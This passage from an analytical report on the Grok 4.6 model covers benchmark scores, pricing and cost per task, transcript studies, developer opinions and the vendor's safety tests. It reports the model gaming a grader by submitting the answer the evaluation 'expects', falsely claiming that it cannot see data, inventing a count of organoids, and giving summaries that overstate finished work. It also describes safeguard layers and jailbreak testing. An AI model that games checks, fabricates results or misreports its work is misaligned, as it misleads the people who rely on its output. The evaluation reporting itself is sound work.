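| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 60.3% | 3.0 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 17.2% | 0.9 |

These add up to 31. Coding and science now make up half the index, and Grok 4.6 earned only about 9 of the 50 points available there. It lost the most points on terminal tasks. In August it earned 14 points from Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it earned only about two from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Terminal-Bench-Science combined, even though together they carry more weight. In Terminal-Bench-Science an agent carries out scientific research tasks at a command line, and Grok 4.6 almost always failed. However, it did twice as well on the new CritPt subset as on the original CritPt.

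The December page still lists Grok 4.6's results on the old tests. With August's weights, those results give an index score of about 59, compared with 31 on the new mix of tests. So about 28 of the 30 lost points come from the change of tests. The other two come from the lower τ³-Banking score and from a GDPval-AA rating that fell after Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates those ratings.

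Reasoning effort explains very little of the difference between the August and December scores. The August score was for high effort and the December score was for xhigh, but the estimate of 59 is also based almost entirely on xhigh results.

### How far rivals had moved

The release of better models can change Grok 4.6's rank and the median score, but it doesn't lower Grok 4.6's own score of 31. A model's percentage on a fixed test doesn't depend on other models, and Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating it uses in the index when it adds each model.

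On 4 September, Claude Fable 5.1 led the index, and GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the index. SpaceXAI now ranked fourth among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, although the new tests may have contributed to that. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 22 September, according to Artificial Analysis' list of announcements.

AA-Briefcase gives a clearer view because all the models are on one scale. Opus 5 led it in August but was 15th, with 1653, in a later ranking on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page. The entries above it included Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some models appear more than once at different effort levels, so fewer than 14 models may have passed Opus 5. Grok 4.6 ranked lower, with 1538.

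The 13-point gap between Grok 4.6 and the median is harder to interpret because the comparison group, models above a certain price, changes over time. The median had fallen to 43 by 6 December. Newer models must account for some of the gap, but some of it probably existed in August, when Grok 4.6 was already well behind Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on hard terminal tasks. Scores for those two models on version 5.0.2 would show how much of the gap dates from August.

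## Prices and the cost of a finished task

SpaceXAI kept Grok 4.5's headline prices for Grok 4.6, but a long agent run could cost about 30% more for the same number of tokens because SpaceXAI raised the price of cached input, which is text it has already processed in an earlier request. In August, Grok 4.6 was far cheaper per token than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its cost advantage per finished task was smaller, and in one September comparison GPT-5.6 Sol matched its score for less money.

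### The price list

These were the prices in August 2026, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, requests under 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| Grok 4.6, requests of 200,000 tokens or more | $4.00 | $1.00 | $12.00 |
| Grok 4.6, fast variant | $4.00 | $1.00 | $12.00 |
| Grok 4.5, requests under 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $0.30 | $6.00 |
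| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |

According to SpaceXAI's documentation, the higher rate for long requests applies to every token in the request, not just those above the threshold. Reading 199,000 tokens of new text therefore costs 40 cents, and reading 201,000 costs 80 cents.

SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't say how much faster the fast variant is. Cursor makes it the default on its Pro and higher plans, so subscribers who buy extra usage have to switch it off to get the standard price.

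Cached input for Grok 4.5 originally cost $0.50 (Artificial Analysis, *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026). SpaceXAI later cut that to $0.30 but released Grok 4.6 at the old rate, according to *Grok 4.6 pricing 2026* (Kharisma, 2026), a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents. The guide also lists charges beyond the token price: $5 per thousand web searches, $10 per thousand searches of attached files, and five cents for some requests that SpaceXAI blocks. SpaceXAI's discount for large batches of non-urgent work doesn't cover Grok 4.6.

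Amazon Web Services (AWS) charges SpaceXAI's standard prices for requests it may process anywhere in the world and 10% more for those that must stay in one region. Its slower Flex tier halves the price for work that can wait, and its Priority tier adds 75%.

### Why agents pay mostly for old text

In the earlier discount repair example, the harness resent the growing record at every step, so the model read 1.17 million tokens over thirty steps. Ten more steps would bring the total to 1.96 million, because the record is longest in the last steps. The record itself would be only 88,000 tokens long by then, but the model would have read most of it many times.

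Cached input is cheaper because the provider can store its calculations for the beginning of a request and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. If the harness changes something early in the record, for example by shortening an old search result, the provider has to reprocess everything after the change at full price. Kharisma reports that SpaceXAI recommends labelling each conversation so that all its requests go to the same server, which makes reuse more likely.

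Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens in total, 90% of them cached, and writes 40,000, with every request under 200,000 tokens. The table shows what this would cost with each model if they all used the same number of tokens.

| Model | 200,000 new tokens | 1.8 million cached tokens | 40,000 output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $0.40 | $0.90 | $0.24 | $1.54 |
| Grok 4.5 | $0.40 | $0.54 | $0.24 | $1.18 |
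| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.00 | $0.90 | $1.20 | $3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1.25 | $0.90 | $1.00 | $3.15 |

Cached input makes up 58% of the Grok 4.6 bill and accounts for the whole 36-cent difference from Grok 4.5. The Opus 5 figure uses Anthropic's price of $6.25 per million tokens for writing new text to the cache. OpenAI also charges for cache writes, which would add to Sol's total, while SpaceXAI lists no such fee.

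The proportions in this example are realistic. According to Kharisma, about 90% of the input tokens sent to Grok 4.6 on OpenRouter came from the cache, though the article dates from launch day, so the figure can reflect only the first users. When Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 on its December index, the model read 4.55 billion tokens and wrote 79.9 million, so output was 1.8% of input, compared with 2% in the example.

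A blended price can hide the higher price of cached input. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5* gives a blended price of $1.21 per million tokens, based on seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output. The same mix costs $1.35 on Grok 4.6, only 12% more. Output makes up a much smaller share of agents' tokens than of this mix, so the higher cache price affects them more.

Caching can affect the cost of a run more than the choice of model does. If only half the input in the example were cached, the Grok 4.6 run would cost $2.74, more than twice what the Grok 4.5 run costs with good caching. OpenRouter's customers also paid the higher rate for long requests some of the time. Given their cache hit rate, input on the standard service should have averaged about $0.65 per million tokens, but they paid $0.72. If the higher rate explains the whole gap, about 12% of their input was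 in requests of 200,000 tokens or more.

### Whether Grok 4.6 was half the price

Grok 4.6's list prices were 60% lower than Claude Opus 5's for new input and 76% lower for output. They were 60% and 80% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. "Half the price" therefore understates the discount on new input and output, but there was no discount on cached input, which cost the same for all three models.

In the worked example, these differences average out to almost exactly half. A chatbot that gives long answers to short questions would save more, because most of its cost is for output. An agent that rereads a very long record to make small changes would save less.

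The discount also shrank quickly. By September, OpenAI had cut GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. The worked run would then cost $2.32 on Sol, so Grok 4.6 would be a third cheaper instead of half. When Amplifying checked prices in October, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output, while GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for new input and $10 for output.

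All of this assumes that the models use the same number of tokens for the same job, which they don't. Cost per task, the average amount spent on tokens for one benchmark task, accounts for the difference.

### What finished tasks cost in tests

At launch, Grok 4.6 at high effort cost an average of $0.84 per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 cost the same and scored slightly lower. Three weeks earlier, on the same nine tests, Claude Opus 5 had cost $2.03 and Claude Fable 5 $2.75, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). Grok 4.6 scored within two points of the leader, Opus 5, at about 41% of the cost.

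Buyers who could accept a lower score had much cheaper choices. In a chart discussed by the programmer Simon Willison, DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 50 and costs about $0.028 per task, which is eleven points below Grok 4.6 and a thirtieth of its cost.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less favourable to Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* covers every effort level on version 4.3 of the index, which had harder tests than the August version. It lists Sol at its reduced prices.

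| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | $1.99 | 29,000 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 44 | $1.18 | 20,000 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 44 | $1.86 | 36,000 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 44 | $2.32 | 38,000 | 11.3 |
| Grok 4.6, medium | 43 | $1.50 | 28,000 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 42 | $0.81 | 13,000 | 4.0 |
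| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 39 | $0.50 | 8,000 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.6, low | 35 | $0.48 | 10,000 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 34 | $0.26 | 4,000 | 1.1 |

Sol at xhigh matched Grok 4.6's best score for 37% less money and in roughly half the time. OpenAI's price cut explains only part of the saving. At Sol's August prices, before the cut, the same tokens would have cost about $1.58 per task, still less than Grok 4.6's $1.86. Sol's price per token was higher, but it used few enough tokens to cost less per task.

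The table also shows little reason to choose xhigh for general work. Xhigh cost 25% more than high effort and scored no better on the index, although it helped on circuit design and, slightly, on CursorBench.

Both models produced text at about the same speed in September, with 59 tokens per second for Grok 4.6 at high effort and 65 for Sol at max. Grok 4.6 took longer per task mainly because it wrote more. On the later version of the index, Grok 4.6 averaged 12.8 minutes per task, about half the 24.7 minutes that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* gives for Claude Opus 5 at max.

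On this index, Grok 4.6's 36,000 output tokens cost 22 cents at $6 per million, about an eighth of the $1.86. Nearly all the rest must have been input. Artificial Analysis wrote in its launch report that the output price "dominates cost in reasoning-heavy workloads". That may be true of exam questions, where a short prompt leads to pages of reasoning, but it wasn't true here.

### Fewer steps on CursorBench and AA-Briefcase

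The coding results on CursorBench are similar. 24/7 Wall St. reported in August that Grok 4.6 at xhigh cost $2.81 per task on version 3.2. For the same version, Cursor lists Claude Opus 5 at $8.23 and Claude Fable 5 at $17.32, both at max effort and with slightly lower scores than Grok 4.6. This was probably Grok 4.6's best result for value.

The advantage was smaller on the harder version 4.0. The figures below come from Cursor, except the last column, which is cost divided by number of steps.

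| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Tokens reported | Steps | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 46.6% | $11.95 | 85,384 | 106 | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 41.7% | $8.23 | 42,944 | 99 | $0.08 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 41.4% | $6.10 | 49,814 | 56 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 40.7% | $4.87 | 31,995 | 57 | $0.09 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 40.4% | $5.20 | 41,387 | 48 | $0.11 |

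Each step cost about as much on Grok 4.6 as on Opus 5 at max effort, despite Grok's lower token prices. Grok 4.6 cost less overall because it finished in about half as many steps. Opus 5 at low effort did slightly better than Grok 4.6 at high effort for 33 cents less, so a developer already paying for Anthropic's model had little to gain by switching.

The 41,387 reported tokens would cost only 25 cents even at the output price, so they must be mostly or entirely output. That leaves about 95% of the $5.20 for input. Cursor doesn't publish input token counts, but if many requests passed 200,000 tokens, the doubled rate would help explain the high cost per step.

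By December, Grok 4.6 was no longer good value on this kind of work. According to Cursor, it scored 41.3% on version 4.1 at high effort, for $4.28 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored 50.0% for $2.85, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at max scored 48.4% for $1.14.

Grok 4.6 also takes fewer steps on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, averaging about 53 turns per task compared with about 103 for Opus 5 at max. Artificial Analysis also reported averages of about 0.5 billion input tokens for Grok 4.6 and 2.0 billion for Opus 5, as though these too were per task. They can't be per task, because half a billion tokens over 53 turns would be 9.4 million per turn, nearly nineteen times what fits in Grok 4.6's context window.

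The figures make sense as totals for all 91 tasks in the benchmark. That would mean Grok 4.6 read about 5.5 million tokens per task, or 104,000 per turn, and Opus 5 read about 22 million, or 213,000 per turn. The price supports this interpretation. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) measured $17.79 per task for Opus 5 at max. At 50 cents per million, 22 million cached tokens cost $11, which leaves a plausible $7 for new input and output. If Opus 5 had read two billion tokens per task, each task would have cost at least $1,000.

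If 90% of Grok 4.6's 5.5 million input tokens per task were cached, they cost about $3.60, before output and any long-request charges. That is roughly a fifth of the Opus 5 bill, and the saving is much larger than on CursorBench. Judges preferred Opus 5's work, but a firm that needs many adequate memos might reasonably choose Grok 4.6.

### Whether Grok 4.6 cost more to run than Grok 4.5

The higher cache price explains only part of the cost increase, because Grok 4.6 also used more tokens than Grok 4.5. In September, Grok 4.5 averaged 27,000 output tokens and 8.4 minutes per index task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. Grok 4.6 averaged 36,000 tokens and 10.1 minutes. Reasoning tokens in the output rose from 10,000 to 19,000. These figures probably come from the same version of the index, though the Grok 4.5 comparison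 doesn't specify one.

The extra 9,000 output tokens cost about five cents. Extra input could cost much more, because the harness may resend some of the model's output as input at every later step. If input also grew by a third, the cost of the worked example would rise from $1.18 on Grok 4.5 to $2.05 on Grok 4.6, an increase of 74%.

Actual bills rose too, although none of the comparisons is fully like-for-like. Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per index task in July, and Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 in August. The cache price can't explain the increase, because SpaceXAI was charging $0.50 for both models when each was measured. A change in the calculation might explain some of it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it described a simple average over all tasks, in which thousands of cheap exam questions would outweigh the agent work. By August it was weighting each test by its share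 of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5*). If the change came after the July measurement, the true increase was smaller than the difference between the two figures.

On CursorBench 3.2, Grok 4.5 at high effort cost $1.51 per task, and Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort cost 86% more. Some of that increase is due to the higher effort setting. The evidence is still enough to conclude that Grok 4.6 cost more per task, but not to say exactly how much more.

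Better results offset part of the increase in cost. On DeepSWE, where the success rate rose from 54.0% to 65.9%, a 74% higher cost per attempt would mean a 43% higher cost per solved task. That may be worth paying for problems Grok 4.5 couldn't solve, but Grok 4.5 was the better buy for work it already handled well. Running Grok 4.6 at low effort didn't change this, since it scored 52 on the August index, four points below Grok 4.5 at high effort.

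### Why $4.68 is not a price increase

In December, Artificial Analysis' page on Grok 4.6 listed a cost of $4.68 per index task, more than five times the August figure. Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests, and the December figure is for xhigh effort instead of high. SpaceXAI hadn't raised its prices.

The September results separate the effect of the new tests from that of the extra effort. Moving from the August index to version 4.3 raised the cost at high effort from $0.84 to $1.86. Going from high to xhigh on version 4.3 raised it to $2.32, and moving to the December index doubled that to $4.68. The new tests multiplied the cost by about 4.5, and the extra effort by only 1.25. The new tests had replaced short exam questions with long agent tasks, such as those in AA-Briefcase, which require millions of input tokens each.

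A fair comparison uses another model's cost on the same tests. Opus 5 at its max setting cost $11.82 per task, apparently on version 5 of the index, so Grok 4.6 still cost about 40% as much, almost the same ratio as in the summer. But Opus 5 scored 44 and Grok 4.6 scored 31, whereas the two had been nearly equal in quality on the earlier tests.

### Paying for failures and for checking

Cost per task includes failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the user retries until one works, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) applies this to Grok 4.5, where an attempt costs $0.19. A success then costs $0.21 on average if 90% of attempts work and $0.30 if 65% do.

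Checking usually costs more than retrying. If a person spends *R* on checking each attempt and always recognises a failure, the cost per usable result becomes (*c* + *R*)/*p*. The Ruby on Rails benchmark provides real costs and success rates for this formula. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report in *Agents on Rails* that Grok 4.6's 63 runs cost $49 in total. Their first report and September update give costs for the other models below, all at their default effort. The $10 checking cost assumes ten minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour.

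| Model | Runs solved, of 63 | Token bill for all runs | Tokens per solved run | Including a $10 check of every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 | $12.16 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52 | $3.31 | $0.06 | $12.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | about $33 | $0.62 | $12.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 | $12.93 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52 | $49 | $0.94 | $13.06 |

Grok 4.6's token cost per solved run was less than half that of Opus 5. If checking costs more than about $9 per run, Opus 5 becomes cheaper, because the programmer has fewer failures to review. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved as many runs as Grok 4.6 at a fifteenth of the token cost, but adding the cost of checking nearly erases that difference too.

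The order in the last column is uncertain. Kryukov and Petrov estimate the noise in each score at about five percentage points, enough to move Grok 4.6's total by roughly 80 cents either way. Retries also help less than the formula assumes, since a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

Both problems are worse in legal work. Grok 4.6 passed 15.8% of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark, so by the same formula a lawyer would have to read more than six drafts to find one that met every requirement. In practice, the lawyer would correct the first draft, so the cost would depend mostly on how long the corrections took, which none of these benchmarks measures.

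## What transcripts and users' reports show

Grok 4.6 reasoned at far greater length than Grok 4.5. In its transcripts, the extra reasoning fixed serious statistical errors on some tasks but led it to abandon sound answers on others. The most detailed evidence comes from LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model*, published the day after the release. LatchBio, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents on biological data, analysed 1,716 trajectories from short tasks.

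### More reasoning, but no more steps

*EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) describes 106 tasks in epigenomics, the study of the chemical marks and packaging that help control which genes are active. In each task, the agent gets data from partway through a realistic workflow, makes one decision within the larger analysis, and returns an answer that a program can grade. Although the tasks are short, the best of 16 combinations of model and harness in the original study passed only 45% of its attempts.

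Grok 4.6 improved most over Grok 4.5 on EpiBench and on TxBench, LatchBio's therapeutics benchmark. LatchBio judged it about as accurate overall as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cheapest way to reach that accuracy. Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 only on SpatialBench (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 146 problems in spatial biology, which includes mapping gene activity across a slice of tissue.

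Grok 4.6's median amount of reasoning was five to eight times Grok 4.5's on every benchmark. On TxBench, both models took a median of 14 turns and made 14 tool calls, so Grok 4.6 reasoned more between actions. SpaceXAI's model card advertises "fewer steps and fewer output tokens than other frontier models", but on LatchBio's tasks Grok 4.6 produced more output than any other model.

### Eight donors, not 10,785 samples

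One task was to identify which of ten genes differed significantly in activity. The data came from thousands of barcodes, each labeling a tiny spot of tissue, but all the tissue came from eight donors. Grok 4.5 treated roughly 10,785 barcode-level measurements as independent samples, declared all ten genes significant, and failed all three attempts.

We can learn a lot about eight people by measuring their blood pressure 1,300 times each, but treating the results as a study of 10,000 people is a classic mistake. When comparing groups of donors, the true standard error is the naive one multiplied by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of measurements per donor and *ρ* is the share of variation due to differences between donors. Here *m* is about 1,348. Even if *ρ* were only 0.05, the factor would be about 8, so an apparent difference of eight standard errors would really be about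 one.

Grok 4.6 recognised that barcodes from "only 8 donors" were not independent. It combined each donor's barcodes into one sample, tested the eight samples, and correctly found no significant genes. It passed on all three attempts.

In another example, the agents had to determine whether two kinds of neuron were mixed together or separate. Grok 4.5 calculated an enrichment score of 2.59, wrote in its notes that this mostly reflected the neurons' shared location in one brain region, the striatum, and submitted 2.59 anyway. Grok 4.6 restricted the calculation to the striatum, got 1.0, and correctly concluded that the neurons were randomly mixed.

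Both successes were on spatial tasks, where Grok 4.6's overall score fell. LatchBio chose them to illustrate better reasoning, so they don't show how often the model's reasoning improved.

### Computing 800 and reporting 100

The extra reasoning did harm in a task that apparently involved choosing the minimum number of molecules a barcode needs to count as real tissue instead of background. A common method is to rank the barcodes by molecule count and look for the "knee", where the count drops sharply. Grok 4.6 found knees between 638 and 979 across the samples, with a median of 824.5, so it settled on 800 and called that final.

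Then it reopened the question. It cited from memory a recommendation of 50 to 100 in the literature on this measuring technique, switched to 200, and declared the task finished. Finally it reported 100, on the grounds that the evaluation "expects 100 as the answer". It wrote down an answer five times in one run, whereas Grok 4.5 computed one value and reported it.

The published range was a fair reason to look again. Grok 4.6 could usefully have examined the barcodes with between 100 and 800 molecules, for instance to see whether they lay on the tissue. In the passages LatchBio quotes, it instead guessed what the grader wanted. A scientist using the model has no grader, and would receive a threshold one-eighth as high as the one the data supported.

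LatchBio found the same pattern in a task that asked Grok 4.6 to identify the genes cells need to survive. The model adjusted a cutoff until it produced exactly 553 genes, a number it recalled from a paper, and then submitted a list of 6,917.

### Claiming that the data were missing

In over 10% of runs, Grok 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it could not see the data, even when it had already listed the files. LatchBio reports that Grok 4.5 rarely did this. In one run, Grok 4.6 wrote that it had no access to the sequencing files or the tools to read them, then later used those tools to count 236 million mapped reads.

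Grok 4.6 recovered in that run but not in another, where it had to count living organoids, small lab-grown clumps of tissue, in a microscope image. It asked for someone to upload the image, although the file was already in the data folder. It then wrote that it would "simulate the output" and reported a made-up count of 46 viable organoids.

LatchBio did not report how many of these false claims led to an invented result. If one in ten did, about 1% of all runs would contain one, and a laboratory that ran 500 analyses unattended would receive about five invented results. These might not be detectable from the final answer, because 46 is an ordinary number of organoids. Someone would have to check the transcript to see that the agent never read the image. A harness could do part of this check automatically by rejecting any result from a run in which the agent never opened the input file.

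The cause is unknown. Phrases such as "As an AI, I can't directly process" sound like a chatbot without tools, so the model may have learned them from chat-style training data. Grok 4.6 probably did not learn to make such claims simply by copying the typical behaviour of its teacher, Grok 4.5, which rarely made them.

### Corrupted output

The other new fault was garbled text. On the tasks both models attempted, LatchBio counted 226 split tokens (words broken in two by a stray space) from Grok 4.6 and 21 from Grok 4.5. Grok 4.6 also wrote out its end-of-output marker 134 times, compared with 7 for Grok 4.5, and got stuck repeating itself four times, compared with none.

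Much of the increase in split tokens may come from the greater length. Grok 4.6 split almost eleven times as many tokens while writing five to eight times as much reasoning, so the rate per token of reasoning may have risen by only a third, or it may have slightly more than doubled. Users, however, care more about how many faults each job contains. LatchBio also found that the corruption tended to increase with the length of the reasoning, so long jobs may be worse affected.

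Some of these faults are easy to catch. If the model garbles the command that signals completion to the harness, the run may continue or stop with an error. A split inside data is more dangerous. In one run, Grok 4.6 put a space in the middle of "EPITHELIAL" in the name of a gene set its code was searching for. Python would run that line without an error and find no match, and a later step could easily report the empty result as a real absence.

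### Whether the model checks its own work

These transcripts give mixed evidence for SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.6 tests its own work more on long runs. The best support comes from a task on how tightly DNA is packed, where Grok 4.6 compared four statistical methods and based its answer on the values that stayed stable. This was a real check because the methods could have given different results. Grok 4.5 used one method, and its answers ranged from 44.7 to 86.4.

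Reopening the 800 threshold involved no new test of the data, though it looked like a check. The number of tool calls on TxBench didn't change, which also suggests that most of the extra effort there went into reconsidering rather than testing. These results don't refute SpaceXAI's claim, which concerns longer runs than LatchBio's, but they do show that a model can deliberate more without verifying more.

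Kryukov and Petrov examined 756 runs by 12 models, including Grok 4.6, on their Ruby on Rails benchmark. GLM 5.3 reran the test suite about 20 times per run, while most models reran it three to six times, but the number of reruns did not predict which models solved more tasks. Kryukov and Petrov have published every transcript, so anyone can count how often Grok 4.6 tested its last edit.

The August transcripts may not describe later versions of the model. On 1 September, LatchBio reported that a newer checkpoint under the same name handled hazardous biology requests much better. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) promoted this result as independent the same day. Neither source reported whether the newer checkpoint still claimed that data were missing or still split its tokens. Without that information, a laboratory using Grok 4.6 should have someone trace its results back to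 the data. SpaceXAI itself advises against autonomous high-stakes decisions without appropriate human oversight.

### Factual accuracy and search

SpaceXAI's own tests also found that Grok 4.6 had become less reliable with facts. It ran both tests below in Grok Build.

| Model | Hallucination rate (lower is better) | DeepSearchQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 0.98% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.6, high | 1.7% | 81.6% |
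| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 1.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 3.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | not reported | 75.0% |

The hallucination test measures how often a model makes an unsupported or invented claim in a single answer to a factual question. Grok 4.6's rate is still low, at about one answer in 59, but it is higher than Grok 4.5's, which was about one in 102. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, a gap of this size could easily be chance, and it would reach two standard errors only with about 2,000.

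DeepSearchQA consists of questions that require several searches and combining the results. Grok 4.6 answered 18.4% of them incorrectly, about a quarter more than Grok 4.5's 14.7%. This matters because SpaceXAI promoted the model at launch for uses that included "researching a topic". The company had no obvious reason to make its new model look worse than its old one, so the decline is worth taking seriously even without a margin of error.

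Artificial Analysis gives Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort a hallucination rate of about 40% on AA-Omniscience, part of the Intelligence Index. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Grok 4.6 answered about 21% of all questions wrong and declined about 32%, which shows that it often guessed when it didn't know. SpaceXAI's rate of 1.7% comes from different questions and a different calculation, so the two figures don't contradict each other. By December, the best Gemini 4 models had a rate of 4% on Artificial Analysis' test.

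### What developers reported, and their ties

Developers' opinions differed widely. The last five people in the table appeared in The AI Daily Brief's *Grok 4.6 Shows How Fast Your AI Options Are Expanding* (2026), a podcast episode from the day after launch. Their names come from the episode's automatic transcript and may be misspelled.

| Developer | Known tie to Cursor or SpaceXAI | Use | Verdict |
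|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Zakariasson | Works at Cursor | Several weeks of daily work | His default model |
| Theo, of the t3dotgg channel | Cursor gave him early access to Grok 4.5 | Code audits, code changes and games | Smarter than Grok 4.5, but he won't keep using it |
| DeepakNess | Subscriber on a promotional offer | Light use in Grok Build | Good, but slower than Grok 4.5 |
| Martin Casado | His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in both | Highly technical tests | Strong |
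| Pavel Huron | None mentioned | Searching for 105 hidden bugs | Perhaps his new default |
| Justin Schroeder | None mentioned | Early use | Can't be trusted |
| Mehul Mohan | None mentioned | 30 minutes | Incomplete work, worse than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Timmy McKeegan | None mentioned | Not specified | Puts completeness above everything, including cost |

Zakariasson, who works at Cursor, has the closest tie, but his criticisms are among the most useful. His *Grok 4.6 – A field guide* (2026) describes asking for a spreadsheet app twice, once with a two-page specification and once with three sentences. The two apps were nearly identical. Adding one sentence that asked the model to check its work did make a difference. The model then opened the app, clicked through it as a user would, and fixed the faults it found. When he skipped this step on another project, the model's summary implied that a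 feature was finished when it didn't work. He now writes down what counts as done instead of trusting the summary. His experience suggests that other users should ask for checks too.

He also offers some support for SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.6 produces better first drafts of visual work. Given the same request for a strategy game, Grok 4.5 built a flat prototype and Grok 4.6 built a 3D world on its first try. He still found that Grok 4.6 needed more guidance on 3D scenes and video, where checking its own work is harder.

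Theo had a much worse result with 3D. According to YouTube Summaries' *Grok 4.6 catches up on benchmarks but loses its edge*, Grok 4.6's 3D version of his game opened to a black screen, and after the model fixed that, the controls were reversed. One look at the running game would have revealed the black screen, which fits Zakariasson's advice to ask for checks explicitly. The model did well on real code, producing a sensible security audit and a change of about 1,000 lines. These details should be treated with caution because the summary is second-hand and gets some model names and prices wrong.

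Schroeder made the most serious accusation, that the model made dangerous mistakes and later tried to cover them up. The podcast quotes no transcript, so listeners can't tell whether the model concealed its mistakes or unintentionally misreported them. DeepakNess wrote in *Grok 4.6 is here* that he hadn't used the model enough to judge its long-running work.

Personal trials can reveal problems that benchmarks miss, such as a misleading summary or an annoying delay, but they can't show how common those problems are. Mohan and McKeegan formed nearly opposite impressions of how thorough the model was, and either could be right about his own tasks. Huron's trial was the closest to an experiment, because he used real codebases and had the results judged blind, but the podcast gives no scores. GitHub (2026), which sells access to Grok 4.6 through Copilot, reported especially good results on longer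 coding tasks in its internal tests, but it didn't publish any figures either.

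## SpaceXAI's own safety tests

Grok 4.6 refused nearly all openly dangerous requests in SpaceXAI's tests, slightly more than Grok 4.5 did. It did worse than Grok 4.5 on a public jailbreak test, on honesty under pressure and in conversations about self-harm. SpaceXAI published no results on several failures that matter in a long-running agent, such as sabotage or obeying instructions hidden in a file. It had tested an earlier Grok for both in April.

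Most of the figures below come from the model card, and SpaceXAI ran most of the tests itself. Its safety documents use the names SpaceXAI and xAI interchangeably.

### The layers of safeguards

SpaceXAI relies on several safeguards, so that a request that gets past one may still fail at the next.

The first is refusal training, which xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes for the model released in April. The company fine-tuned the model on examples that reasoned through the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful and harmless requests to teach it to tell them apart.

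The second is the system prompt, a set of instructions the company places ahead of the user's text. It tells the model to be honest, to avoid refusing harmless or hypothetical discussions, and to take special care with anything that could lead to a weapon of mass destruction.

The third layer is a set of filters, separate programs that read the conversation and can stop a request before the model answers. They cover child sexual abuse material, self-harm, biological and chemical weapons, and hacking. SpaceXAI applies the filters for severe harms only on "some deployment surfaces", and the card doesn't list which.

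Finally, xAI says it looks for patterns of abuse in sessions and accounts after release. This can catch someone who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If the model and a filter each missed 5% of dangerous requests independently, only one in 400 would get past both. But a well-disguised request may fool both. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* found that on disguised biology tasks, nearly all refusals came from the model itself. That suggests the model's judgement was good, but also that the other layers added little protection against such requests.

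### What the model can do without safeguards

SpaceXAI switches the safeguards off when it tests what a model is able to do, because a refusal would hide the ability. It leaves them on to test what the model agrees to do. A high score on an ability test is therefore a reason for stronger safeguards, and doesn't mean that the public can use the ability.

The table shows the main ability tests. Both models ran at high effort.

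| Test | Task | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce and exploit known software flaws | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit known flaws in web applications | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| SecureCodeReview | Fix security flaws without adding new ones | 49.4% | 58.7% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer questions on hacking | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 65.5% | 67.4% |
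| WMDP-Bio | Answer questions on hazardous biology | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Chem | Answer questions on hazardous chemistry | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| LAB-Bench | Answer questions on practical laboratory work | 71.1% | 80.7% |
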